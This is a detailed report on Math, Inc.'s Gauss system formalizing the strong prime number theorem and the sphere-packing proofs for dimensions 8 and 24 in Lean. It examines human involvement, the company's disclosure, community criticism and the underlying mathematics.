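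- Gauss improved in mid-January 2026, shortly before it finished dimension 8, and the company has not explained what changed. Poiroux told Scientific American only that the team was too small to work on sphere packing and the system at once, and had chosen the system.
- The intermediate code is missing. The sphere-packing code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss cut it to about 200,000, and the company declined to share its history. That history could show in what order Gauss proved the lemmas and which approaches it abandoned.

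Later accounts have filled few of these gaps. Someone who attended the company's talk at MIT in September 2025 found it "very light on technical details". *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) surveys Lean agents but describes Gauss only by its inputs and the size of its output. Hariharan and colleagues promise a paper with more technical detail on how the project was finished, once the remaining work is done.

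### A better model or a better harness

The January improvement could have come from a stronger language model or from a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Experiments on other systems show that either can have a large effect. Rammal and colleagues tested AutoformBot on a set of lecture notes with 39 target statements. With the same harness and budget, it completed 92% of them using Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

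They then kept Claude and removed parts of the harness. On a smaller budget, the full system completed 77% of the targets. It completed 57% without the agent that analyses failed attempts and records lessons for the next worker, and 51% without the agent that checks finished targets and orders repairs. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) reports a larger effect on a different benchmark, where adding the AIProver harness to Claude Code raised the share of faithful formalizations from 41.9% to 79.8%.

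Over the rest of 2026, general-purpose agents came to need less direction. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Numina Fuse*, describe a system that began the year as a fixed sequence of agents, paced by human review, and ended up with one agent that assigns the work itself. In November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor wrote in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that the special workflows and skills they had needed in February and March were now largely unnecessary. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports formalizing a major theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations with collaborators in roughly 48 hours. The formalization has 414,000 lines, about twice as many as the released sphere-packing code.

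Given this trend, a newer base model is a plausible explanation for the January jump. But people were still splitting difficult steps for Gauss in September, so a harness that automated the splitting could also explain the jump.

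## Earlier runs: de Bruijn's bound and the strong prime number theorem

Math, Inc. lists two large formalizations before sphere packing: a result related to the abc conjecture in June 2025 and the strong prime number theorem that September. An earlier system, Trinity, produced the first, and Gauss produced the second. In both cases, a mathematician had already broken the proof into small statements.

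### De Bruijn's bound and the Trinity system

The radical of a whole number n, written rad(n), is the product of the different primes that divide it. In the sum 1 + 8 = 9 the three numbers multiply to 72 = 2³ × 3², so the radical is 2 × 3 = 6, which is less than 9. The abc conjecture states that such sums are exceptional. For any ε > 0, only finitely many triples of positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor should satisfy

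rad(abc) < c^(1−ε)

Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always* contains a Lean proof that exceptions are rare, a weaker result than the conjecture itself. Among triples of numbers up to N, at most a constant times N^(2/3) are exceptions. For N = 1,000,000, that bound is the constant times 10,000, out of roughly 300 billion triples without a common factor.

This follows from a short counting argument. Since a, b and c share no prime factors, rad(abc) equals rad(a)·rad(b)·rad(c). If this product is below N^(1−ε), two of the three radicals have a product below N^(2(1−ε)/3). Nicolaas de Bruijn's work shows that very few numbers up to N have the same radical, so the number of possible pairs is below a constant times N^(2/3). Any two of a, b and c determine the third, so the same kind of bound holds for triples.

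Morph Labs credits Trinity with all the statements, proofs and documentation. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) treats Morph as the former name of Math, Inc., which would explain why the company lists the result beside Gauss's. The software environments in which Gauss's agents run are also called Trinity. But no public source says how much of the June system went into Gauss, so the result is better evidence about the team's methods than about Gauss.

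Morph's Trinity system started from the paper and a human-written plan of 67 lemmas, and produced 3,599 lines of Lean, according to *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Morph's announcement, however, in a passage that Shkotin (2025) quotes in *Trinity*, described a system that "systematically processes entire papers". In *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, a discussion among Lean users that Srinivas (2025) opened, Kevin Buzzard explained that the plan was not a blueprint in the usual sense. As he understood it, Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Morph, had supplied only a list of statements, with a note of which earlier ones each used, and no proofs. Morph added detail when Trinity could not prove a lemma, though apparently not often.

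Bhavik Mehta, of the sphere-packing team, was well placed to check the result because Mehta and a colleague had written definitions for the same problem before any AI took part. Mehta proved in Lean that Trinity's definitions agreed with theirs. Mehta also restated the theorem to remove an odd assumption, which required evidence that the set of exceptions is finite. The set is always finite, because every number in a triple lies between 1 and N. Trinity's version also requires ε < 1/100, but this loses no generality, because a larger ε makes the inequality harder to satisfy and so can only remove exceptions.

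### What the strong prime number theorem states

The prime number theorem estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. In its simplest form it states that the ratio of π(x) to x/log x tends to 1, where log is the natural logarithm. A closer estimate is the logarithmic integral Li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. The first formula gives 72,382 and the second about 78,627. The strong form limits how far off the second can be:

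π(x) = Li(x) + O(x·exp(−c√(log x)))

for some constant c > 0. The O means that, for large x, the error is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets.

Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao set this theorem as a challenge in January 2024, when they started a volunteer project called PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, or PNT+. They wanted to build towards Chebotarev's density theorem, a generalization they expected to be needed for a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to slides by Kontorovich, the project began on 31 January and had proved the basic theorem by 8 April. By July 2025 it had also proved a "medium" form, with (log x)^(1/10) in place of √(log x). The index of the project's forum, *PrimeNumberTheorem+*, lists a thread from that month celebrating the result.

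The exponents 1/10 and 1/2 come from what one can prove about the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of primes. A standard formula expresses a weighted count of primes as an integral involving this function, along a vertical line in the complex plane. Moving the line to the left makes the integral smaller, but the path must not cross a zero of the zeta function. Suppose there are no zeros within a distance δ to the left of the line with real part 1, up to height T. Then the error, as a fraction of x, is roughly

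exp(−δ·log x) + 1/T

if we ignore powers of logarithms. The first term comes from the shifted line and the second from cutting off the integral at height T.

For the medium form, which Kontorovich (2024) listed in *Outstanding Tasks V6*, the volunteers used a region of width δ = c/(log T)⁹. The two terms are then about equal when log T is (log x)^(1/10), up to a constant, which gives the medium error term. The classical region is wider, with δ = c/log T, and the terms balance when log T is about √(log x), which gives the strong error term. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, with the constants set to 1 for illustration, the medium error term is about 5.6 times smaller than the trivial error x, and the strong one is about 3.9 million times smaller.

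Proving the wider zero-free region takes more results from complex analysis. An important one is the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which bounds the size of a holomorphic function on a disc, given its value at the centre and an upper bound for its real part on a larger disc. The theorem helps express the logarithmic derivative ζ′/ζ as a sum over nearby zeros plus a controlled remainder, which leads to the zero-free region.

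Gauss finished the formalization in three weeks. Math Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* gives its size as about 25,000 lines, with 1,100 theorems and definitions. In *Gauss*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Lichtman and Han (2025) described the proof as completing Kontorovich and Tao's challenge. The result was new to Lean, but Song and Yao (2024), in *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*, had already proved a theorem with the same kind of error term in Isabelle, another proof assistant, with the explicit constant c = 1/3653.

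### Which files Gauss wrote

Gauss wrote the statements and proofs in four files on complex analysis, logarithmic derivatives, the zeta function and the zero-free region. Three more files came from PNT+. Poiroux explained that the company changed a few statements in those files to fit the new exponent and used Gauss to repair the proofs.

Maksym Radziwill, a PNT+ contributor, found that the company had merged "big chunks" of the volunteers' medium proof into its own with minor changes, including bounds for separate pieces of the integral. Gauss's new work was therefore mainly in reaching the wider zero-free region, since much of the argument from there to the primes already existed.

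### How people supervised the run

Kontorovich divides AI-assisted formalization into four jobs. A decomposer breaks the argument into small steps, a translator states them in Lean, a solver proves them, and a conductor decides what to do after a failure. In the September run, Lichtman was the decomposer and Gauss was the translator and solver.

The blueprint was the main human contribution, although a language model generated some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked through it mostly from the simplest lemmas upwards. When Gauss got stuck, the staff used its diagnoses to decide what to change.

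Poiroux gave the example of a lemma named `I_is_antiderivative`. Judging by its name, it states that differentiating a certain integral gives back the integrand. A textbook might cover this in a few lines, but the step was too big for Gauss. A mathematician had to supply intermediate statements, and the lemma ended up with its own dependency graph.

When Gauss translated a correct blueprint badly, the staff changed the blueprint's informal wording. So they steered Gauss largely by rewriting mathematics in ordinary language, which a mathematician can do without being fluent in Lean. They still had to read Lean to check the critical statements.

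Gauss seems to have needed less help as the three weeks went on. Poiroux said its performance improved along the way, and that the gaps between blueprint steps were larger near the final theorem. The company may have improved the system, or the lemmas Gauss had already proved may have helped.

### A true statement that is useless

The checks by hand were necessary because Lean cannot tell whether a true statement is the intended one. Here is Jason Rute's example, which Lean reads in whole numbers as 0 < 1, followed by the intended statement:

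```lean
theorem half_as_whole_number : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
theorem half_as_real_number : (1/2 : ℝ) < 1 := by norm_num
```

The same tactic proves both statements, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the problem. The difference matters when a later step needs x/2 < x for a positive real number x. Multiplying the second statement by x gives this inequality. The first statement only means 0 < 1, so multiplying it by x gives 0 < x, which we already knew.

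A real case occurred in PNT+ a few months later, though Gauss was not involved. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality containing n^(3/2), in which Lean had evaluated the exponent 3/2 as 1. GitHub Copilot had translated the statement, and Tao had accepted it because it looked right. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof then proved it very quickly. Tao remarks that a person might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy.

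False statements are easier to catch, because AlphaProof looks for a proof of each statement and of its negation at the same time. Kontorovich writes that it disproved "embarrassingly many" of the statements he had prepared for PNT+. He could usually see which assumption he had left out. Searching for a proof of the negation would not flag 0 < 1, however, because that statement is true.

Christian Szegedy, who led the team behind Gauss, told Kontorovich that such errors don't matter in the long run. If a wrong statement is useful, someone will try to use it and find the mistake, and if nobody uses it, it does no harm. Kontorovich disagrees, and illustrates the problem with the claim that for every ε > 0 there is a whole number N with 1/N < ε. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so N = 0 proves this. People would notice the error only when they tried to use the claim to show that 1/n tends to 0. Kontorovich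 holds himself responsible for every formal statement, even if a machine translated it.

Szegedy's view holds up well for intermediate lemmas, provided that the formal statement of the final theorem is correct, a condition Tao states explicitly. If that statement is correct and the kernel accepts the proof, a bad lemma along the way has wasted time but has not made the theorem false. No later step tests the final statement, so someone has to read it and the definitions it uses.

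### Criticism from other Lean users

The code compiled, but other Lean users doubted that anyone could build on it. David Renshaw ran a tool that looks for shortcuts at every step of a proof. It found one lemma that duplicated another and two that followed trivially from existing results. Alastair Irving, a PNT+ contributor, noticed that the company had switched off most of the linters, which check code for common faults. The check for unused variables was also off, so some theorems had assumptions that their proofs didn't need.

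Filippo Nuccio searched for the keywords `structure` and `class`, which Lean users need to define new kinds of bundled objects, and found neither. He thought a human team would have defined some for a project of this size. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all very basic. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa replied that an AI system will write abstractions if instructed to. Matthew Ballard guessed that experts could design a structure and let the system fill in the rest. The dimension 8 project came close to that arrangement, since the sphere-packing team had already defined its packings as structures.

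The blueprint also drew criticism. Adam Topaz thought that most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof and that calling it "high level" was generous, though Topaz still found the result really impressive. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense compared with those of other projects.

Rute also objected to the company's comparison of its three weeks with the 18 months that PNT+ had taken. The volunteers were not Lean experts, and learning was a large part of the project. They also didn't work at a steady pace. In *restarting progress*, Kontorovich (2024) apologized for a long delay over the summer. Most importantly, Gauss started from the volunteers' results, so its three weeks came on top of their 18 months. Rute still saw value in both the fast and the careful approach.

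The volunteers then had to decide what to do with the new code. Kontorovich (2025), in *Merging with Morph*, hoped that PNT+ would need only about 1,000 lines of it. Irving thought PNT+ would need about half the code and expected tidying it to be "a fairly thankless task". Tao suggested a new blueprint for human formalizers and observed that the project had unwritten goals for how the formalization should be organized and how people should produce it.

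So volunteers began to prove the theorem again. In October Radziwill wrote a new proof of Borel–Carathéodory and improved a related bound on derivatives. For a function whose real part is at most M on a disc of radius R, the bound on the disc of half that radius fell from the blueprint's 128M/R to 12M/R. The work was still going on in January, when Rossi (2026) asked in *Math-Inc Pulls* whether PNT+ still wanted its own version. Irving found a gap in the volunteers' blueprint, which took the logarithm of a complex function directly. This fails because complex logarithms have many values. The remedy is to construct an antiderivative, and mathlib already had a lemma for that.

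Buzzard, who was leading the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said he would be "elated" if Math, Inc. finished first. But he was also "genuinely scared" that AI companies would prove useful theorems in poor code, announce them and move on, leaving nobody to tidy the code for mathlib.

### The January 2026 rerun

The version of Gauss that arrived in mid-January repeated the strong prime number theorem in two to three days, about seven to ten times as fast as the first run. By then a finished blueprint existed, including the intermediate statements that people had added after failures. If Gauss worked from it, only part of the speedup came from a better system, because even the September version would have avoided many of the first run's delays with that blueprint.

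## Completing the dimension-8 proof

In autumn 2025, Math, Inc. used an earlier version of Gauss to fill 30 sorrys in the dimension-8 project. In January 2026, a much stronger version took five days to prove everything that was left. The mathematicians heard about the January work only when it was over.

### From first contact to disclosure

Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. contacted the team shortly after Harmonic did in late October, according to the Lean community's history. Math, Inc. says the collaboration began in November. The team learned of the 30 sorrys, including one for a contour integral, in a meeting with Lichtman and others from the company. The company says this early work covered modular forms, basic facts about packings, and radial Schwartz functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin.

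After some pull requests, the messages stopped. The team waited more than two months for an explanation, so the silence must have begun before the end of November. The maintainers assumed that Math, Inc. had lost interest. In a joint talk at the Bologna workshop in early December, Hariharan and Viazovska invited AI companies to take part in the project.

The stronger Gauss arrived in mid-January. Math, Inc. has not published the dates of its five-day dimension-8 run, but it must have taken place between then and the evening of 29 January. People were still working on the same gaps during that fortnight. On 21 January, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project*, a talk by Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck (2026) to other Lean users, covered the remaining problems. Hariharan still held the weekly packathon on 27 January, online because of snow, though Gauss may already have proved the results on the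 agenda.

Jesse Han emailed Hariharan at ten in the evening on 29 January to propose coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. When they met, Han asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested focusing on dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had finished it. Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, remembers him turning up at the office door "looking pale".

### How much Gauss added

Hariharan and colleagues report that the run expanded the project from about 20,000 lines of Lean to 80,000. A later pass cut this to 60,000. Gauss added an average of 12,000 lines a day, while people had taken nearly two years to write the first 20,000. This comparison overstates Gauss's productivity, because its code is more repetitive than a person's would be. Anyone can count the lines in the starting and shortened versions, but the company is the only source for the length of the run.

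Math, Inc. also reports that the team expected to need six more months for dimension 8 "with existing tools". Six months is about 36 times as long as five days, but this compares calendar time, not labour, since the team were students and academics with other work. The existing tools presumably included Claude and Aristotle, which the team was already using, so the estimate isn't for unaided work.

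The final code is sorry-free, so it must prove or bypass everything that was missing in January. Gauss may not have proved each missing step as the blueprint proposed, and Hariharan and colleagues were still working out how closely the new code matches the intended proof.

The important definitions were already in place. When Kevin Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed new ones, Christopher Birkbeck used OpenAI's Codex to list them. It counted 161, and the ones Birkbeck looked at were mostly basic, such as the right half of the complex plane.

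### How the Fourier transform bends the path

The hardest gap was the proof that â = a and b̂ = −b. The function a is a sum of six integrals, I₁ to I₆. The swap of I₅ and I₆ causes no trouble, but the Fourier transform should also turn I₁ + I₂ into I₃ + I₄, and back again. These sums are

I₁ + I₂ = ∫ φ₀(−1/(z+1)) (z+1)² exp(πi|x|²z) dz, from −1 up to −1+i and across to i

I₃ + I₄ = ∫ φ₀(−1/(z−1)) (z−1)² exp(πi|x|²z) dz, from 1 up to 1+i and across to i

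The calculation is in Hariharan's thesis. The transform replaces the exponential in the first sum by z⁻⁴ exp(πi|x|²·(−1/z)). Now substitute w = −1/z, which gives

z⁻⁴ dz = w² dw

(z+1)² = (w−1)²/w²

−1/(z+1) = −1 − 1/(w−1)

The factors w² cancel. The function φ₀ repeats with period 1, so the −1 in the last line makes no difference to its value. The result is the integral of

h(w) = φ₀(−1/(w−1)) (w−1)² exp(πi|x|²w)

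which is precisely the integrand of I₃ + I₄.

The integrand has come out right, but the path has not. The substitution sends −1 to 1 and leaves i where it is, as it should. The corner of the old path goes to

−1/(−1+i) = 1/(1−i) = (1+i)/2

when it ought to go to 1+i. The vertical side of the old path becomes a quarter of the circle with centre ½ and radius ½, running from 1 to (1+i)/2. The horizontal side becomes a quarter of the circle with centre i/2 and the same radius, running from (1+i)/2 to i. To finish the proof, one has to show that h has the same integral along this bent curve as along the straight sides through 1+i.

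On paper this is a one-line application of Cauchy's theorem. The usual version requires h to be holomorphic on an open region containing both paths, but both paths start at 1, which lies on the real line, where h isn't defined. People discussed the problem in June and July 2025 in *Complex analysis*, a thread that Massot (2025) opened. Antoine Chambert-Loir suggested formalizing an elementary proof of the general theorem. Buzzard asked whether there was an open set containing the path on which the integrand was holomorphic, and Hariharan replied that there wasn't.

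### The integrand near 1

The integral makes sense only if h behaves well as w approaches 1. Write w = x + iy. The size of φ₀ depends mainly on the imaginary part of its argument, which here is

Im(−1/(w−1)) = y/|w−1|²

From the series for E₂, E₄ and E₆ one finds that φ₀ = 518,400q + …, where q = exp(2πiz). When the imaginary part of its argument is large, φ₀ therefore has size about 518,400·exp(−2π·Im). On the vertical line above 1, where w = 1 + iε, the imaginary part is 1/ε, and h has size at most about

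518,400 · ε² · exp(−2π/ε)

This tends to zero fast and is already below 10⁻²³ at ε = 0.1. Setting h(1) = 0 therefore makes h continuous along the line.

Buzzard at first got the opposite answer because the blueprint stated that φ₀(z) = O(e^(−2πiz)) as the imaginary part of z grows. For z = it, e^(−2πiz) equals e^(2πt), which grows with t, so the estimate for h near 1 becomes ε²·exp(2π/ε), which blows up. The correct bound is O(e^(2πiz)). The blueprint's bound is true, because a function that shrinks is also bounded by one that grows, but it is too weak to be useful here. Seewoo Lee found the same sign in the published paper.

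However, Buzzard was right to worry about some ways of approaching 1. If w approaches almost along the real line, so that y is much smaller than |w−1|², the imaginary part above is close to zero. There are such points arbitrarily close to 1 where h is enormous. Any proof has to avoid them, so the shape of the region matters.

### The wedge and the Poincaré lemma

Hariharan and colleagues describe Gauss's solution in a few words, as a "wedge-set deformation based on the Poincaré lemma". Here is how such an argument works, with a wedge chosen for illustration (the one in Gauss's code may be different). Let W be the set of points with

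y > ½|x − 1|

This is an open wedge that stands on its tip at 1 and widens upwards.

Both paths lie inside W except at their common starting point. Neither path goes below the line x + y = 1, which joins 1 to i, although the corner of the bent curve lies on that line. So y ≥ 1 − x wherever x < 1, which is stronger than the condition for W. On the vertical side, where x = 1, the condition is just y > 0.

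The wedge also excludes the flat approaches. Inside it |x−1| < 2y, so |w−1|² < 5y² and

Im(−1/(w−1)) > 1/(5y)

As w approaches the tip from anywhere inside W, y tends to zero, this imaginary part tends to infinity, and h tends to zero.

The Poincaré lemma is a result about when one can integrate a differential expression back to a function. In the plane, take two functions P and Q on a convex region with ∂P/∂y = ∂Q/∂x. The lemma provides a single function whose partial derivatives are P and Q. For a holomorphic function, the Cauchy–Riemann equations, which relate the derivatives of its real and imaginary parts, supply the condition. Since W is convex and h is holomorphic on it, h has an antiderivative H on W, with H′ = h. One can even write it down. Fix a point w₀ in W and set

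H(w) = ∫ h(w₀ + t(w−w₀)) (w−w₀) dt, for t from 0 to 1

This integrates h along the straight segment from w₀ to w, and convexity keeps the segment inside W.

Once H exists, the shape of a path no longer matters. The integral of h from a point p to i is H(i) − H(p) along any path in W. Cut a short piece off the beginning of each path, so that the bent curve starts at p and the straight-sided path starts at a nearby point r. The two integrals then differ by

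(H(i) − H(p)) − (H(i) − H(r)) = H(r) − H(p)

which is the integral of h along the segment from p to r. Let p and r both tend to 1. The segment shrinks to nothing and h tends to zero on it, so the difference tends to zero. The pieces cut off at the beginning contribute nothing in the limit either. The two full integrals are therefore equal, and the Fourier transform of I₁ + I₂ is I₃ + I₄.

The other direction takes little extra work, because applying the Fourier transform twice to a radial function returns the original function. Together with the swap of I₅ and I₆, this proves â = a. For b, a function ψ_S built from theta functions replaces φ₀, and it also decays fast enough near 1. The substitution produces an extra minus sign, but the path has to move in the same way, giving b̂ = −b. Gauss's code has a separate file for each of the two deformations.

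This is much easier to formalize than the staircases of squares in Hariharan's thesis, which would have required a formula in Lean for every staircase and a proof that the integrals converge. With an antiderivative, the only thing left to prove about the arcs is that they stay inside the wedge.

People had sketched the main idea in public long before the run. In June 2025 Junyan Xu suggested finding an antiderivative on a star-shaped region (one with a point from which straight segments reach every other point), using shrunken copies of the contour and then taking a limit. Xu also posted the formula for H. In July Mario Carneiro proposed cutting off the contour near 1. Heather Macbeth also had a trick for this contour and offered to write it up for the blueprint. The project still lacked a proof in Lean, which Gauss supplied. Nobody outside Math, Inc. knows whether Gauss came across the thread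 or arrived at the method independently.

It is also unclear how this proof relates to the contour integral that the earlier version of Gauss dealt with in the autumn, which the maintainers describe only as "a version of a contour integral". If this proof uses the same integral, the company may have had part of the hardest step before the five days began. The team still had no formal proof of the eigenfunction identities in January, so the autumn result either covered a different step or did not complete the argument in the public project.

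### A result the theorem did not need

Gauss also proved a general fact about modular forms that the sphere-packing proof does not use. An ordinary modular form obeys a transformation rule for every substitution z → (az+b)/(cz+d) in which a, b, c and d are integers and ad − bc = 1. If the rule is required only for a subgroup of these substitutions, more functions qualify, including the fourth powers of theta functions that go into the function b. Gauss proved that the forms of any given weight still make up a finite-dimensional space if the subgroup has finite index, meaning that finitely many shifted copies of it cover the whole group.

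The blueprint listed this as a natural corollary of the team's own result for the full group. The usual proof starts with a form f of weight k for a subgroup of index m and multiplies it by its m − 1 transforms under the rest of the group, which gives a form of weight km for the full group. If the series of f starts at a high enough power of q, so does the product's, and repeated division by Δ, as for the full group, shows that the product is zero. Then f is zero too, so finitely many coefficients determine f.

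For example, the substitutions with c even form a subgroup of index 3. A form f of weight 4 for this subgroup gives a product of weight 12. If the series of f starts at q² or later, dividing the product by Δ twice leaves a form of weight −12, which must be zero, so f is zero. The first two coefficients therefore determine f, so the space has dimension at most 2. Its dimension is in fact exactly 2.

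The pass that shortened the code removed this theorem, presumably because the main theorem didn't depend on it. Birkbeck, who wants the result in mathlib eventually, noticed it was missing on the day of the public announcement. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. restored it within the hour.

### Typos found by Gauss and by people

Gauss is credited with finding two typos. The first was in the project's own material and was found in autumn 2025, while the earlier version was filling sorrys. The second was in the published paper and was found in January.

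Both are separate from the errors people found before Math, Inc. joined. In June, Appenzeller (2025) reported in *Typo in Blueprint* that the formula for ψ_S lacked a minus sign. In early July, Buzzard and Lee found the misleading sign in the bound for φ₀. All of these were writing mistakes that did not invalidate the theorem.

A proof assistant exposes many such slips, because the step after a wrong sign usually doesn't follow. The bound for φ₀ is an exception because it is true as printed. Lean would have accepted a proof of it, and the problem would have appeared only when someone tried to use the bound to show that the integral converges.

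### What people did during the run

Most of what is known about human involvement in the January run comes from Poiroux, who answered questions on 23 February in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) opened when the result became public. Eric Wieser, a longtime contributor to mathlib, had asked about four specific tasks. By Poiroux's account, a person asked Gauss for three of them:

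- An upgrade of the project to Lean 4.28.0. The team's main version was still on 4.27.0 a month later.
- A conversion of the source files to Lean's module system, in which each file declares what other files can see. A file that uses the system can't import one that doesn't, so the conversion had to reach across the project.
- Corrections to `norm_numI`, the team's tactic for arithmetic with complex numbers.

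Poiroux added that nobody told Gauss how to do any of this. When Wieser asked whether anyone had adjusted the blueprint, Poiroux said that nobody had, unlike with the strong prime number theorem, and that the staff had given no mathematical hints.

The three requests are about maintaining the code, so they take little away from Gauss's part in the proof. Even the repairs to `norm_numI` could not have made the kernel accept a false theorem, because it checks whatever proof a tactic builds. The unchanged blueprint is better evidence of how Gauss had improved. In September a mathematician had to add intermediate statements when Gauss got stuck, but in January, if Poiroux's account is complete, Gauss filled such gaps itself. It also had the team's code and detailed blueprint to work from, however.

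The team kept editing its code after Gauss copied it, so some of Gauss's changes fell on the same lines as changes in the latest version of the project. Poiroux resolved these merge conflicts by hand for the released code, and took the blame for having done it badly.

This account comes entirely from the company. Wieser asked for a code history that would show the version Gauss had started from, with Poiroux's conflict resolution as a separate step. Poiroux identified the starting version but said he could share nothing after it. Anyone can therefore see what the mathematicians had written before the run, but not whether Gauss finished on the first attempt, or whether staff restarted it or chose which lemmas it should work on. Anand Rao Tadipatri had asked how long the run took and how far Gauss had split the work among parallel agents. Poiroux said it took five days but did not answer the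 second question.

Wieser then suggested, as a compromise, that the company publish an artificial history in three steps: the starting version, all of Gauss's changes at once, and the merge. This would have kept Gauss's intermediate work private. Poiroux did not take up the suggestion in the thread. Without such a history, outsiders can compare the released code with the starting version, but they can't reliably separate Poiroux's edits from Gauss's.

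## Producing the dimension-24 proof from the published paper

Nobody had written a blueprint for dimension 24. Math, Inc. reports that Gauss formalized the proof in two weeks from the published paper by Cohn and colleagues, searching the literature when needed. The run added roughly 120,000 to 130,000 lines of Lean. Gauss had considerably more to work with than the paper, because the new code builds on the dimension-8 code.

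### What Gauss had besides the paper

Math, Inc. describes the run as "using only the original paper as input", and Auguste Poiroux said in Scientific American that the company gave Gauss the paper and "nothing else". But Jesse Han has acknowledged that Gauss could reuse definitions and proof structure from dimension 8, and Avigad writes that the second result builds on the first. The two proofs also share a repository, which *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), a study of AI-generated mathematics, cites as one work by Math, Inc., Hariharan, Viazovska and others.

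The mathematicians had made their work easy to reuse in dimension 24. In the definitions that Hariharan and colleagues reproduce, the dimension is a variable `d`, so `SpherePackingConstant 24` was defined in Lean before anyone worked on dimension 24. They also state the Cohn–Elkies bound for every dimension. Both proofs use the same Eisenstein series, theta functions and discriminant form Δ.

The paper isn't self-contained either. Cohn and colleagues take their notation for modular forms from Viazovska's dimension-8 paper and refer to her estimates to show that their functions are Schwartz functions. They refer to Cohn and Elkies for the last part of the uniqueness proof. Gauss could use Lean proofs from the dimension-8 project for much of this borrowed material.

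The company's claim is therefore credible only in the narrower sense that Gauss had no plan dividing this particular proof into small statements. Without one, it had to find the intermediate steps and write the new definitions itself. In September 2025, it still needed a mathematician to split up large steps.

### Han's request for help

Han's request to Hariharan on 30 January suggests that Math, Inc. did not yet expect the paper alone to be enough. The company may have wanted a blueprint like the one for dimension 8, or an early attempt may have got stuck.

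The sphere-packing team apparently didn't help, since Avigad writes that Gauss verified the 24-dimensional result "without additional input from the team". Math Inc.'s staff, who include mathematicians, may still have helped. Poiroux's statement in Hariharan's thread that Gauss got no mathematical hints was about dimension 8. For dimension 24 there is only the general statement that Gauss received the paper and nothing else, which leaves unclear whether staff restarted the run, chose among attempts or told Gauss which parts to work on.

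### Constructing the Leech lattice

The density calculation relies on the Leech lattice having one point per unit volume and shortest nonzero vectors of length 2. Proving these facts takes more work than proving the corresponding ones for E8.

The usual construction starts from the binary Golay code, a collection of 4,096 subsets of 24 positions. The size of every subset in the code is a multiple of 4, and every nonempty one has at least 8 members. Now take all lists of 24 integers that satisfy these conditions:

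- The entries are all even or all odd.
- For each possible remainder on division by 4, the positions of the entries with that remainder form a subset in the code.
- The sum of the entries is a multiple of 8 if they are even, and 4 more than a multiple of 8 if they are odd.

Dividing every list by √8 gives the Leech lattice.

A vector has length at least 2 if the squares of the original 24 integers add up to at least 32, since 32/8 = 2². There are three cases to check.

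Suppose first that the entries are odd. If they were all 1 or −1, with c entries equal to 1, their sum would be 2c − 24. Since c is a multiple of 4, this sum would be a multiple of 8, which the third condition rules out. So at least one entry has absolute value 3 or more, and the squares add up to at least 9 + 23 = 32. If the entries are even but not all multiples of 4, at least 8 of them are not multiples of 4. Each of those has a square of at least 4, so the squares add up to at least 8 × 4 = 32. If all the entries are multiples of 4, a vector whose only nonzero entry is ±4 would have the wrong sum, so the smallest possible sum of squares for a nonzero vector is 16 + 16 = 32.

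The other fact, that there is one point per unit volume, follows from counting. One in 2²⁴ integer lists has only even entries. The code contains 2¹² of the 2²⁴ subsets, so one in 2¹² of these even lists satisfies the code condition, and half of the lists that satisfy it have the right sum, which leaves one list in 2³⁷. Odd lists that meet the conditions are equally common, so the total is one in 2³⁶. Dividing by √8 in 24 directions multiplies the density of the points by (√8)²⁴ = 2³⁶, which brings it to one per unit volume.

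A Lean proof also has to construct the Golay code and establish the sizes of its 4,096 subsets, which a computer can do by checking each one. Math, Inc. has not said which construction Gauss used.

### New modular forms in the same framework

As in dimension 8, the magic function combines two eigenfunctions, a and b:

f = −(πi/113218560)·a − (i/(262080π))·b

The modular forms behind a and b are new. In place of φ₀, the function a uses

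φ = (25E₄⁴ − 49E₆²E₄ + 48E₆E₄²E₂ + (25E₆² − 49E₄³)E₂²) / Δ²

and b uses a polynomial in theta functions, also divided by Δ².

Cohn and colleagues first found φ by matching numerical conjectures. They later noticed that they could find it more directly, because the possible numerators form a five-dimensional space and the growth that φ must have at the two ends of the imaginary axis determines φ up to a constant factor. A formalizer can skip this search, because the Lean proof only has to show that the finished formula has the right properties.

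One such property accounts for the familiar factor sin²(π|x|²/2) in a. Under z → −1/z, φ satisfies

z¹⁰ φ(−1/z) = z²φ(z) + zφ₁(z) + φ₂(z)

where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ all repeat with period 1. Take the left side at z + 1, subtract twice its value at z, and add its value at z − 1. The terms with φ₁ and φ₂ cancel. The first term leaves 2φ(z), because (z+1)² − 2z² + (z−1)² = 2. This identity lets one move the paths of integration and rewrite the expression containing the sine as a sum of integrals that make sense for every x. The proof in dimension 8 uses the same cancellation with φ₀.

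The Fourier transform argument carries over. In dimension 24, the transform of the exponential introduces a factor of z⁻¹² instead of z⁻⁴, and the integrands of a contain (z+1)¹⁰ and (z−1)¹⁰ instead of (z+1)² and (z−1)². The substitution w = −1/z again cancels the extra powers, and the path bends into the same quarter-circles. The series for φ starts with a multiple of q, as the series for φ₀ does, so the new integrand also tends to zero inside a wedge at the point 1. Gauss could therefore have adapted the hardest part of its dimension-8 proof by changing exponents and formulas, although no published account confirms that it did.

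### The extra inequality

Dimension 8 needed two inequalities between modular forms, and dimension 24 needs three. The first two have the familiar form, for t > 0:

φ(it) + (432/π²)·ψ_S(it) < 0

φ(it) − (432/π²)·ψ_S(it) > 0

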